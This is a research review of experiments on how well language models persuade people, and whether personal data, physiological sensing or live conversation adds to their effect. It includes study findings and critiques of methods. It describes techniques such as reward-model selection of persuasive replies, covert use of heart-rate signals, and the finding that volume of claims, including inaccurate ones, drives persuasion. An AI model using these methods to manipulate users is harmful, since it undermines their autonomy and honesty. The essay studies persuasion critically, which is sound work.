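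In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. The evidence for that penalty is fairly weak, because the overall effect of tailoring on donations was no longer significant (p = 0.069) in a second analysis that accounted for the fixed budget. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 percent and wrongly tailored posts 11.0 percent. Compared with generic posts, correct tailoring raised about a quarter of a cent more per post, and wrong tailoring made almost no difference.

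Caffier and colleagues reused the model's posts from the first experiment, so better tailoring by the model can't explain the change. They recruited new human writers, who this time wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The new writers, new participants or chance could each explain the change.

Ratings of the model's posts were more consistent across the two experiments than donations were. In both, people rated its wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic posts, and its correctly tailored posts as no more persuasive than the generic ones.

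El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), bought advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain. They aimed separate campaigns at women, men, young adults and older adults, and tried three kinds of tailoring: adapting the tone, adding themes that the model associated with the group, and emphasizing parts of the source article that might interest the group. None raised engagement (likes, shares, comments and saves) overall. Among older adults, 14 percent engaged with the ad in an adapted tone and 19 percent with the general one. Engagement may be a poor measure of the text's effect, however, because among women, an ad with a picture and no text had 26 percent engagement, about the same as the tailored versions.

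Meta's delivery software again makes these figures hard to interpret. When El Fraihi and colleagues ran ads without specifying an audience, using a tone meant for women cut the share of men reached from 63 to 54 percent. Ads in a tone meant for older adults reached fewer of them, 8 percent instead of 14. Tailoring therefore affected who saw an ad, sometimes shifting it away from the intended audience, but had no consistent effect on whether people engaged with it.

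Advertising research offers one more hint that generic appeals are hard to beat. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that people liked personality-tailored ads by models and by humans about equally. In a second study, which used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, people chose the model's ads over the human-written ones 59 percent of the time. Neither study compared tailored and generic ads from the same writer, so neither measures how much personalization adds.

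In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that asks about a person's circumstances and then helps that person write a story in which a policy risk disrupts their own life. The system uses personal facts to build the plot, whereas the other studies used them to guide the choice of argument. In an experiment on satellite cybersecurity with 894 people, writing such a story raised support for protective policies by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's scenario, and by 0.67 compared with using the system to write about something unrelated. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, the corresponding gains were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 gain was indistinguishable from zero.

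These effects are large for satellites, and a story about your own commute may well be more gripping than one about someone else's. But the personalized group also spent several minutes writing about the scenario with a model suggesting sentences, which the vignette readers did not do. To isolate the effect of personalization, another group would have to use the same system to write the same story about an invented person.

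### How a gap can appear without a gain

Many matching studies compare messages matched to the reader's traits with mismatched ones. That comparison can show a large advantage for tailoring even when matched messages work no better than a generic one. Suppose a generic appeal for climate action moves both religious and non-religious readers by 6 points. An appeal about caring for God's creation moves religious readers by 6 points and non-religious readers by 2, while a strictly secular appeal moves non-religious readers by 6 and religious readers by 2. The matched appeals beat the mismatched ones by 4 points, but a campaign that replaced its generic appeal with the matched ones would gain nothing.

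Something similar happened in three of the experiments above. The table gives the invented example first, then Hackenburg and Margetts's messages about NATO, Behl and Zarbock's messages about banning extremist parties, and readers' ratings of the model's posts in the second donation experiment.

| Case and scale | Wrong person | Generic | Right person | Right minus wrong | Right minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
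| Invented example, points of attitude change | 2 | 6 | 6 | +4 | 0 |
| NATO, points of attitude change | 0.96 | 8.37 | 5.62 | +4.66 | −2.75 |
| Party bans, agreement from 1 to 9 | 3.08 | 3.61 | 3.69 | +0.61 | +0.08 |
| Charity posts, rating from 1 to 7 | 4.55 | 4.94 | 4.93 | +0.38 | −0.01 |

Tailoring made the NATO messages less persuasive than generic ones, but a study with no generic version would have reported that tailoring works very well. This pattern did not hold for digital privacy, where Hackenburg and Margetts found that true and false profiles produced the same effect, about 8 points. Behl and Zarbock had GPT-4o argue against the existing views of 271 people in Germany. Across all four topics, tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones and slightly better than wrongly tailored ones, but neither difference was significant.

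Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence can't separate the benefit of a match from the harm of a mismatch, and that researchers who study message matching disagree about this more broadly. Simchon and colleagues' main measure, the distance between reader and ad, has the same limitation.

The distinction between a false profile and no profile also matters to anyone trying to limit persuasion by controlling profiles. In the NATO case, GPT-4 lost most of its effect when given a false profile, but without a profile it could still use its strongest message. Withholding traits therefore restricts persuasion much less than falsifying them.

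### Baselines, ratings and small samples

Generic messages also vary in quality. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect. Matz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only for a short ad for a weekend in Rome. One of the ads it wrote mentioned the Colosseum, Vatican City and luxury accommodations, and ended in three hashtags. Naming a trait gives a model something definite to write about, which might improve the ad for any reader. Matz and colleagues could have tested this by showing some participants Rome ads written for other people's personalities. If those participants had preferred these ads to the generic ones, better writing would be a likelier explanation than personality matching.

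Results also depend on what researchers measure. People may call an ad persuasive because they enjoy it or because it seems to be about people like them. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one iPhone ad, matching it to the participant's extraversion raised ratings but had no detectable effect on what people would pay. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about ads the team had run on Meta. Men, women and young adults all preferred the general version, although it had performed no better than the others on the platform. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between rated persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. With a correlation of that size, many well-liked ads could still change nothing.

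Small studies tend to overestimate effects. With 120 participants, only a fairly large effect counts as significant, so the significant results that get published are disproportionately those inflated by chance. When Matz and colleagues replicated their own study with 471 people and the same iPhone ads, the effect of extraversion fell from 0.40 to 0.29, conscientiousness from 0.29 to 0.20, and openness from 0.36 to 0.16. All three remained significant, so the preferences were probably real, but the first estimates were too high. If journals and researchers also leave small null results unpublished, the literature as a whole will overstate the benefit of matching.

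### "When," not "if"

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected to Hackenburg and Margetts's conclusion in a 2024 letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. They warned against treating the result as conclusive evidence that generative AI can't make personalized persuasion more effective, and offered two explanations for the missing benefit. First, they argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and they plotted the study's own data to support their claim that readers had barely noticed any difference. Second, the profiles contained "simple sociodemographics" and lacked the "rich psychological characteristics" that Teeny and Matz use in their own research, so they argued that a null result was to be expected.

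Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, denied having concluded that personalization doesn't work. Their paper had said that a benefit might appear with better models or other designs, and that its results might be a lower bound. They claimed that microtargeting with current models isn't guaranteed to help, and may need richer data and more complicated methods than many people had assumed. They accepted that the personalization was slight, as they had reported themselves. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only about 4 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat like them.

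They called the argument about demographics puzzling, because decades of political science research show that party, race, age and gender shape people's attitudes, their votes and how they receive messages. Campaigns also have this information on file, but they rarely have personality scores. And unlike several of the studies that Teeny and Matz cited, their own study measured attitude change in a large randomized experiment and tested many attributes.

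Hackenburg and Margetts have the better evidence about what a campaign could have achieved with GPT-4 and a voter file. But their defense of demographics is weaker than it looks, because targeting helps only if the data predict which argument would change a person's opinion. A person's party can predict their opinion of NATO very well and still be of little use in predicting which argument would change it.

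Teeny and Matz reasonably ask when personalization works, but the answer has to be one that an experiment could disprove. If any null result can be explained by saying that the model didn't personalize enough, no experiment can count against the idea. Their suggestion about richer profiles is at least testable, though it has little support so far. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 information about people's beliefs as well as their traits, and Behl and Zarbock built profiles from people's political priorities without using demographics. Neither study found a clear gain over a generic message. The second donation experiment did find one, using only age, gender, politics and religiosity, the kind of simple profile that Teeny and Matz had expected to fail.

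## Experiments on live conversations in which the model is given personal data

In a live conversation, a profile may add little to what the person's own messages reveal, but the model has several turns in which to use it and can drop arguments that aren't working. Researchers have given models demographic facts, stated opinions, hobbies and heart rates. The estimated effects of this data range from a clear loss of persuasiveness to a large gain.

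### A debate experiment and its correction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports 600 online debates involving 900 people in the United States. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of each kind of debate, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" in its arguments.

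The topics were 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and then the software assigned them a side at random. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude, then rated the proposition again. The researchers flipped the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant closer agreement with the opponent.

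They compared the groups using odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 30 people in 100 end up above a certain point on the scale after debating a human who has no personal data. The estimates imply that about 34 in 100 would end up above that point after debating GPT-4 without the data, and about 44 after debating GPT-4 with it. The table gives the estimates, all relative to human opponents without personal data.

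| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data differs significantly from the human baseline. This doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because one estimate can be significant while a somewhat smaller one is not, and the two intervals for GPT-4 overlap from +26 to +77 percent. Testing whether the data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

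The 2025 article compared GPT-4 with and without personal data and gave a P-value of 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that this figure came from a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, personal data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent and a P-value of 0.07. They withdrew the claim that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the plain version, and they advise caution about crediting its advantage to personalization alone.

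The corrected result doesn't settle whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Only about 150 people debated each version of the model, so the experiment can't distinguish a slight loss from a doubling of the odds. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of a confirmed effect to limited statistical power, which is plausible, but a larger sample might not have confirmed it either.

The researchers still conclude that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. Testing that means comparing the 48.7 percent rise for GPT-4 with the 15.7 percent fall for human debaters. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P-value of about 0.05, so the evidence is borderline. The comparison was also a little unfair to the humans, who had to read the profile and work out how to use it within a time limit.

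The format may have made a profile unusually valuable. Many participants were defending positions they didn't hold, so their arguments revealed little about their own reasons. People who talk freely about what they think give a chatbot much more information about themselves, and the same six facts might add less.

It isn't clear how GPT-4 used the facts. Its writing style was much the same with and without them. The researchers hypothesize that the facts changed which issues it brought up.

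### Three ways of using personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample. It included 42,357 people, counted as 76,977 participants because some took part in more than one of the three studies. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had personal data and tried three ways of using it.

The simplest way of giving the model personal data was to add the participant's initial rating of a political statement, and their written explanation of it, to the prompt. For example, the prompt for a model arguing for rent controls might include a participant's rating of 25 out of 100 and her explanation that she expected landlords to sell their properties.

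Another method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The team trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first study. About half of these examples included the participant's rating and explanation, plus nine more facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue. In principle, a model could learn from this which approaches had worked on which people. But the models in the original conversations had seen at most the rating and explanation, so they had never deliberately tailored what they said to a participant's age or party, and the examples may have contained little tailoring of that kind to imitate.

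The most elaborate method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the participant's opinion would move. Again, about half of the training examples included the personal data. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In a random half of conversations, the reward model also had the participant's data, so the same reply about landlords could score higher for one person than for another.

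A reward model can only choose among the replies it is given. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the most advanced models wrote candidate replies too similar for selection to help much. If so, this would have limited personalization as well.

Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This average combines separate estimates for each study, type of model and training method, giving more weight to the more precise ones. None of the three methods increased persuasion by more than one point in any study. By comparison, the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's later training were 3.5 points apart.

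Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that personalization works, and that even a small effect can matter if a chatbot talks to enough people. They also take the result as support for theories that people differ only slightly in which messages persuade them.

### What "a twentieth" means

Giving the model personal data moved opinion by an additional 0.43 points. That is about a twentieth of the 8.5 points that conversations without personal data moved it, which is the closest comparison. It is also about a twentieth of the 8.34 points for a model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible.

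Adding people's opinions, reasons and demographics would have made the chatbot about 5 percent more persuasive. A campaign that already has a persuasive chatbot could compare that gain with the cost of collecting the data.

Both versions of the chatbot could read the participant's messages, so the figure does not mean that a twentieth of the chatbot's persuasiveness came from knowing about the user. If a chatbot that couldn't read the messages would move people by 4 points, reading them added 4.5, and the profile added another 0.43, audience modeling would account for about half of the effect. The experiment would give the same result if the chatbot would move people by 8.4 points without reading the messages, reading them added only 0.1, and the profile still added 0.43, but audience modeling would then account for very little of the effect.

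The prompt method is especially likely to understate the value of knowing the user, because it gave the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, which people usually reveal anyway in their first message or two of a political argument.

An average gain of 0.43 could mean that nearly everybody moved slightly further, or that personal data helped a lot with a few participants and made no difference to the rest. A campaign that could identify those few in advance would find the data much more useful than the average suggests.

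### Heart rate and pupil size

The participants in both experiments could have told the chatbot everything in their profiles. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested signals that people don't knowingly give. Twenty-four people each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot argued against opinions that the participants had picked from a list because they held a clear position on them.

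In two of the four conversations, the system sent the model the person's average resting heart rate and pupil size, and how much each had varied during the latest turn. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through the session, after one conversation with sensing and one without.

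In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After the experimenter told them about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The experimenter always told them at the midpoint, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot might also have contributed to the drop.

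Across the whole session, sensing was also associated with an extra 0.57-point shift in opinion toward the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point toward that position in 53 percent of conversations with sensing and 26 percent of those without.

But when Wei and colleagues switched the signals off, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so either change could explain the result. Asking a model to consider how the other person is feeling might well improve its replies even if it receives only their words.

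A small pilot study did separate the signals from the instruction. Four researchers judged whether the model's replies adapted to the speaker's emotion. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgments when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the signals. So the signals changed what the model wrote. But the pilot didn't measure persuasion, and the judgments don't show that the model identified anyone's emotions correctly.

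A simpler explanation may be that participants found plain assertions more persuasive than a stream of questions. In the conversation logs, an average of 68 percent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92 percent with sensing off. If that explains the result, heart rates mattered only because they happened to make the model ask fewer questions. A better control would keep the instruction but secretly feed the model another participant's signals. If the model persuaded people just as well, its success couldn't depend on reading the person it was talking to.

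The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A shift of 0.57 on a seven-point scale is nearly a tenth of the scale's range, about as much as an entire conversation produced in the British experiments. It would be surprising if a coarse reading of heart rate and pupil size added that much.

### Explanations in the user's own terms

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), personal data affected only how the assistant presented its arguments. The researchers asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about an imaginary city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

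They then asked questions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it "contextualized" the arguments by saying it would draw on the person's background to explain things, then using analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies. Half of each group got a warm version of the assistant that added greetings, praise and emojis.

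Yazan and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire afterward. They defined reliance as going along with the assistant by rejecting the budget, and persuasion as losing confidence in the experts.

Neither contextualization nor warmth had a detectable effect on trust or reliance. With every version of the assistant, 54 to 60 percent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

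The neutral assistant with no personal touches was the most persuasive, reducing confidence in the experts by 11.5 points. The contextualized version reduced it by 4.4 points, the warm version by 4.0, and the version that was both warm and contextualized by 8.2. After adjusting for differences between the participants, contextualization reduced the neutral assistant's effect by 7.6 points (1.0 to 14.2). It seemed to increase the warm assistant's effect by 4.1 points, but that increase was not significant. Averaged over both tones, contextualization reduced the effect by 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

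The loss might have come from padding. Contextualized answers were about 21 words longer than the 98-word baseline, and the extra analogies added no new information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that tailoring can signal an intent to persuade. The tailoring was obvious here, because the assistant named the person's background before explaining anything, and participants who got contextualized answers had read beforehand that it would use their details.

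This experiment kept the arguments fixed and tested analogies tailored to the person, a technique more familiar from teaching, such as explaining voltage to a plumber in terms of water pressure. The analogies made the assistant no more convincing on average. Because the arguments were fixed, the experiment can't show what happens when a persuader uses personal facts to choose a better argument. Yazan and colleagues also didn't test whether the analogies helped people understand the flood barrier, which leaves open whether an analogy can improve an explanation without making an argument more persuasive.

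### Small studies with large effects

The four experiments used different scales, but each increment can be roughly converted to a percentage of the scale's length. The debate figure is the least certain because it requires turning odds into an average shift.

| Experiment | People | Personal data | Increment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 42,357 in total | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine more facts | +0.43 | +0.22 to +0.64 |
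| Salvi and colleagues | About 300 facing GPT-4 | Six demographic facts | About +6 | About 0 to +12 |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size, plus an instruction | +9.5 | +1 to +18 |
| Yazan and colleagues, neutral tone | 205 | Work, studies or hobbies | −7.6 | −14.2 to −1.0 |
| Yazan and colleagues, warm tone | 202 | Work, studies or hobbies | +4.1 | −2.5 to +10.7 |

The large study and the debate experiment conflict less than they appear to. The large study's gain of 0.43 points lies inside the debate experiment's interval, so both could be measuring the same small effect. The large study's interval excludes zero, but the smaller experiments had far too few people to detect a gain of that size reliably. If ratings vary as much as they did in the flood-barrier study, doing so would take nearly 50,000 people in each group.

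The smaller studies may overstate their effects, as the first test of the personality-matched iPhone ads did. Yazan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in research on voters by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025). Personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy in a post hoc analysis of three experiments with personalized chatbots. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization and found no significant difference between that group and the personalized one.

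The large study therefore deserves far more weight than the others when the personal data consists of opinions, stated reasons and ordinary demographic facts. Its models date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer models might make better use of a profile, or they might learn more from the conversation, which would make the profile less useful.

The large study provides much less evidence about kinds of data it didn't include, such as physical signals or a record of months of earlier conversations. The sensing experiment is a good reason to run a bigger trial with a proper control, but it had only 24 participants and a confounded comparison, so it doesn't show that reading someone's pulse makes a chatbot more persuasive.

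## Experiments that remove one part of the persuasive conversation at a time

Experiments with profiles don't show how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes by reading what people type. Some researchers have instead started with a persuasive conversation and removed parts of it. If beliefs change just as much without a part, that part wasn't necessary, but if they change less, either that part or something else lost with it was contributing.

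This reasoning can go wrong when one ingredient can replace another. If a model can persuade people with either facts or warmth, removing only one would barely reduce its persuasiveness, so removing them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

### Taking apart the conspiracy dialogues

The most thorough experiments of this kind are in *Just the Facts*, where Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to find out why talking to a model makes people doubt conspiracy theories. Their two studies included 2,193 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and the person rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. In the standard version, they then had three rounds of chat with a model that argued against the theory, and rated the sentence again. Their first ratings averaged about 81.

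The first study used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second used GPT-5.2, compared the full dialogue with a single message, and added a control group that chatted about firefighters, pets or the American medical system.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 | 26 |
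| Model informs rather than persuades | 11.6 | 33 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 18 |
| Participant knows the model will try to persuade | 9.1 | 27 |
| Participant expects a debate | 11.9 | 28 |
| Model may not use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 | 7 |
| **Second study** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 | 43 |
| Single message | 11.8 | 19 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 | Not counted |

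Banning facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, by about 7.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 11.4). Keeping replies short halved the word count without detectably weakening the effect. Changing how or when people rated their belief made no detectable difference either. The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent).

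The comparisons in the first study could reliably detect only losses of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. Telling people about the persuasive aim might therefore reduce the effect by 2 or 3 points without the study detecting it. Each of these versions, apart from the one without facts, very probably kept at least half of the effect.

### What the ban on facts also removed

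The standard instructions told GPT-4 to persuade each user "based on their reasoning." The instructions for the version without facts omitted those words. They also banned counterevidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, and it is hard to answer a person's reasons without using at least one of these. So the version without facts also lost most of its ability to make responsive counterarguments, which answer the reasons and objections a person has stated.

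The conversations support this. One participant rated the theory that the US government orchestrated the destruction of the Twin Towers at 60. The model asked them to imagine the heartache of the bereaved families, and the rating stayed at 60. Among participants who explained their reaction to this version, 24 percent complained that the model had gone off topic or been superficial, compared with 4 percent for the other versions. A few people still changed their minds. One participant's rating of a UFO cover-up theory fell from 85 to 10 after the model described how stories grow as people retell them.

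No version kept the facts while hiding the participant's reasons from the model. In every version with an argument against the theory, including the single message, the model received the participant's explanation before writing. Even the instructions to inform rather than persuade included a request to address the user's claims in detail. A clean test would be to give the model only the name of the theory and ask for the best case against it. The experiments therefore show that facts and arguments matter a great deal, but not how much it helps to aim them at the believer's own reasons.

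The researchers' analysis of the messages suggests that rebutting a participant's specific claims matters more than presenting many facts. GPT-4o rated how much each opening message rebutted those claims with evidence, other explanations or flaws in the logic. A message one standard deviation higher on this measure was associated with an extra 4.9-point fall in belief. But each additional specific factual claim in a conversation was associated with almost no change in belief (between 0.10 points less and 0.09 points more). In the standard dialogues, opening messages with more claims scored somewhat lower on rebuttal. These findings are only correlational, and some people's reasons may be easier both to rebut and to give up.

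### One belief about steel, three replies

Suppose a woman believes that explosives brought down the Twin Towers, because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. She might read in a fact sheet that the fires reached about 1,000°C and that investigators blamed the collapse on the aircraft impacts and the fires. But steel melts at about 1,500°C, so that temperature seems to prove her right. A model in the conspiracy experiments used the same figure in its argument, but gave it as the temperature of the steel itself.

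A message targeted at her traits might use a profile that describes her as a 52-year-old veteran who votes Republican. It could praise the firefighters who climbed the stairs and quote engineers who had served in the military, rather than federal officials. She might like it better than the fact sheet, but it doesn't mention her objection about the steel.

A reply to her stated reason could agree that the fires didn't melt the frame. It could then explain that steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, so a beam carrying a heavy load can sag and give way long before it melts. If she then asked about the glowing metal that witnesses saw pouring from one of the towers, a model in a live conversation could answer that too.

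The reply that addresses her reason requires much less information about her than the targeted message does. It requires one sentence that she typed, but not her age, party or military service. A physics teacher would correct the same misconception in almost the same words.

A fact sheet could also include the point about weakened steel if its author guessed that many readers would raise it. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* describes a similar use of chatbots to deliver counterarguments to common questions and concerns. When most people share the same few objections, prepared answers might work nearly as well as a reply written for one person. Conspiracy theories are harder to prepare for because people can give very different reasons for the same belief.

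### Fact sheets against replies

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a fact sheet against a reply. It reports one experiment with 472 people, run days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another with 1,042 people, run days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some talked with a model that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted with a model about something unrelated.

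Participants again rated a theory they had described in their own words. The dialogue reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts. The list alone therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat in each experiment.

The list did better on a standard question about whether there was a cover-up or conspiracy. In the Trump experiment, its effect was nearly 4 points, compared with 7 for the dialogue, but in the Kirk experiment it was only about 1.5 points. One possible explanation is that a fixed list can weaken a general suspicion but often misses a person's particular reasons. The estimates are too imprecise to tell whether this is right.

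The dialogue and the list also differed in several ways besides fit. People had to reply to the model, and the model was trying to change their minds, whereas the list only gave facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman after the attempt on Trump's life, and the model used less evidence than in conversations about older theories. It more often asked open questions or urged caution while so little was known, which a list of facts probably wouldn't do.

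A fairer comparison would show some people a message written for them and others a message written for someone else who holds the same theory. The messages would be equally long and well written, and only their fit to the reader would differ.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for a conspiracy theory, then told participants that it had misled them. A second instance of the model rebutted every specific false claim the first had made. Participants ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. But they got the disclosure and the rebuttals together, and learning that a model has just misled you might be enough on its own to make you more skeptical.

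*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studies replies that ask abusive posters to be more civil. LLaMA2-13B, a small, older model, wrote replies to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, and about 4,800 crowd workers rated replies from seven versions of the system. Even the generic version was given the comment it was answering, so the study tests the value of additional context, not the value of responding to what someone said.

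The extra context helped a little. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply thought the model was more likely to persuade the comment's author when it had also read earlier messages in the thread and ten of the author's previous comments. A second group of raters saw the background too, and they rated only the version that had read the thread but not the previous comments as significantly more likely to persuade the author than the generic one.

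Four other versions, all fine-tuned on examples of replies, did worse than the generic one, but context probably wasn't the cause. One of them received the same thread and comment history as an untuned version, yet 91 percent of its replies contained no request or appeal for better behavior, while the untuned version's replies always included one.

These ratings are guesses about how someone else would react. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues (2024) in which contextualized replies could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Someone posting abuse may not have a reason that a counterargument can answer, unlike a survey participant who has just spent several minutes explaining their beliefs.

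### What a conversation adds to a message

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared live conversations on political issues, which lasted nine minutes on average, with static 200-word messages. Conversation was 41 percent (2.9 points) more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52 percent (3.6 points) more persuasive with GPT-4.5. This advantage combines the effects of responding to people, giving them more information, and holding their attention for longer.

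Extra information could account for much of the advantage. Of the eight instructions the researchers tried, the one that emphasized facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens and exchanges personal stories, did worse than the simple instruction.

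Instructions that produced more fact-checkable claims (a higher "information density") generally persuaded people more, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, 10 to 12 additional claims could explain the whole advantage of conversation over a static message. A difference of that size is plausible, because a 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts.

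But the 0.30 figure comes from comparing different instructions, which also changed the tone and structure of what the models wrote. In the same experiments, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive when a reward model chose among candidate replies, but they made only about 1.2 more claims. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain less than 0.4 points of the gain. The reward model may have picked replies that fitted the conversation better, but it may also have picked replies that were written more clearly.

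The conspiracy experiments also suggest that some claims persuade more than others. The single message contained fewer than half as many claims as the full dialogue but had about four-fifths of its effect. Later claims may add less than earlier ones, or answering a person's stated reasons once may produce most of the effect.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game that all used the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transit. The chatbot got the best ratings from its users and increased how important they thought the topic was. So a conversation seems to have some advantage even when it adds no facts, at least in how people rate it. This may be because the chatbot could answer questions and react to comments, or because it was more engaging. The experiment doesn't separate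 these explanations.

Alavi and colleagues also quizzed people a day later on what they remembered. People who had played the game thought they had learned less than the essay readers did, but they scored higher. Experiments on blocking persuasion therefore shouldn't rely on students' own opinions to check whether the teaching still works.

### Expert persuaders and a slower AI

If models persuade by understanding their audience unusually well, they should keep an advantage over skilled people even when both write the same amount. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in 2026 as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

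The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000 in prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI beat them by 4.6 points and beat the canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment on giving to Save the Children, AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters by letting them practice against the AI, showing them how well each of their earlier conversations had gone, and showing them what the AI would have written in their place. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

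The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of its replies, based on the debaters' messages. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. Under the limits, it wrote about 55 words and took 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, leaving a difference of 0.0 points between it and the debaters (with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6).

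The slower AI could still read everything people wrote to it, so the AI's usual lead over the debaters seems to come mostly from how much it can write, not from a better understanding of the listener. But shorter replies also leave less room for answering objections. People rated the slower AI 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and 7 points lower for making them feel understood.

Slowing the AI also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations with people and AI, the number of claims predicted almost 90 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims predicted about 75 percent. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims, so a persuader could gain from making more claims even if some were false.

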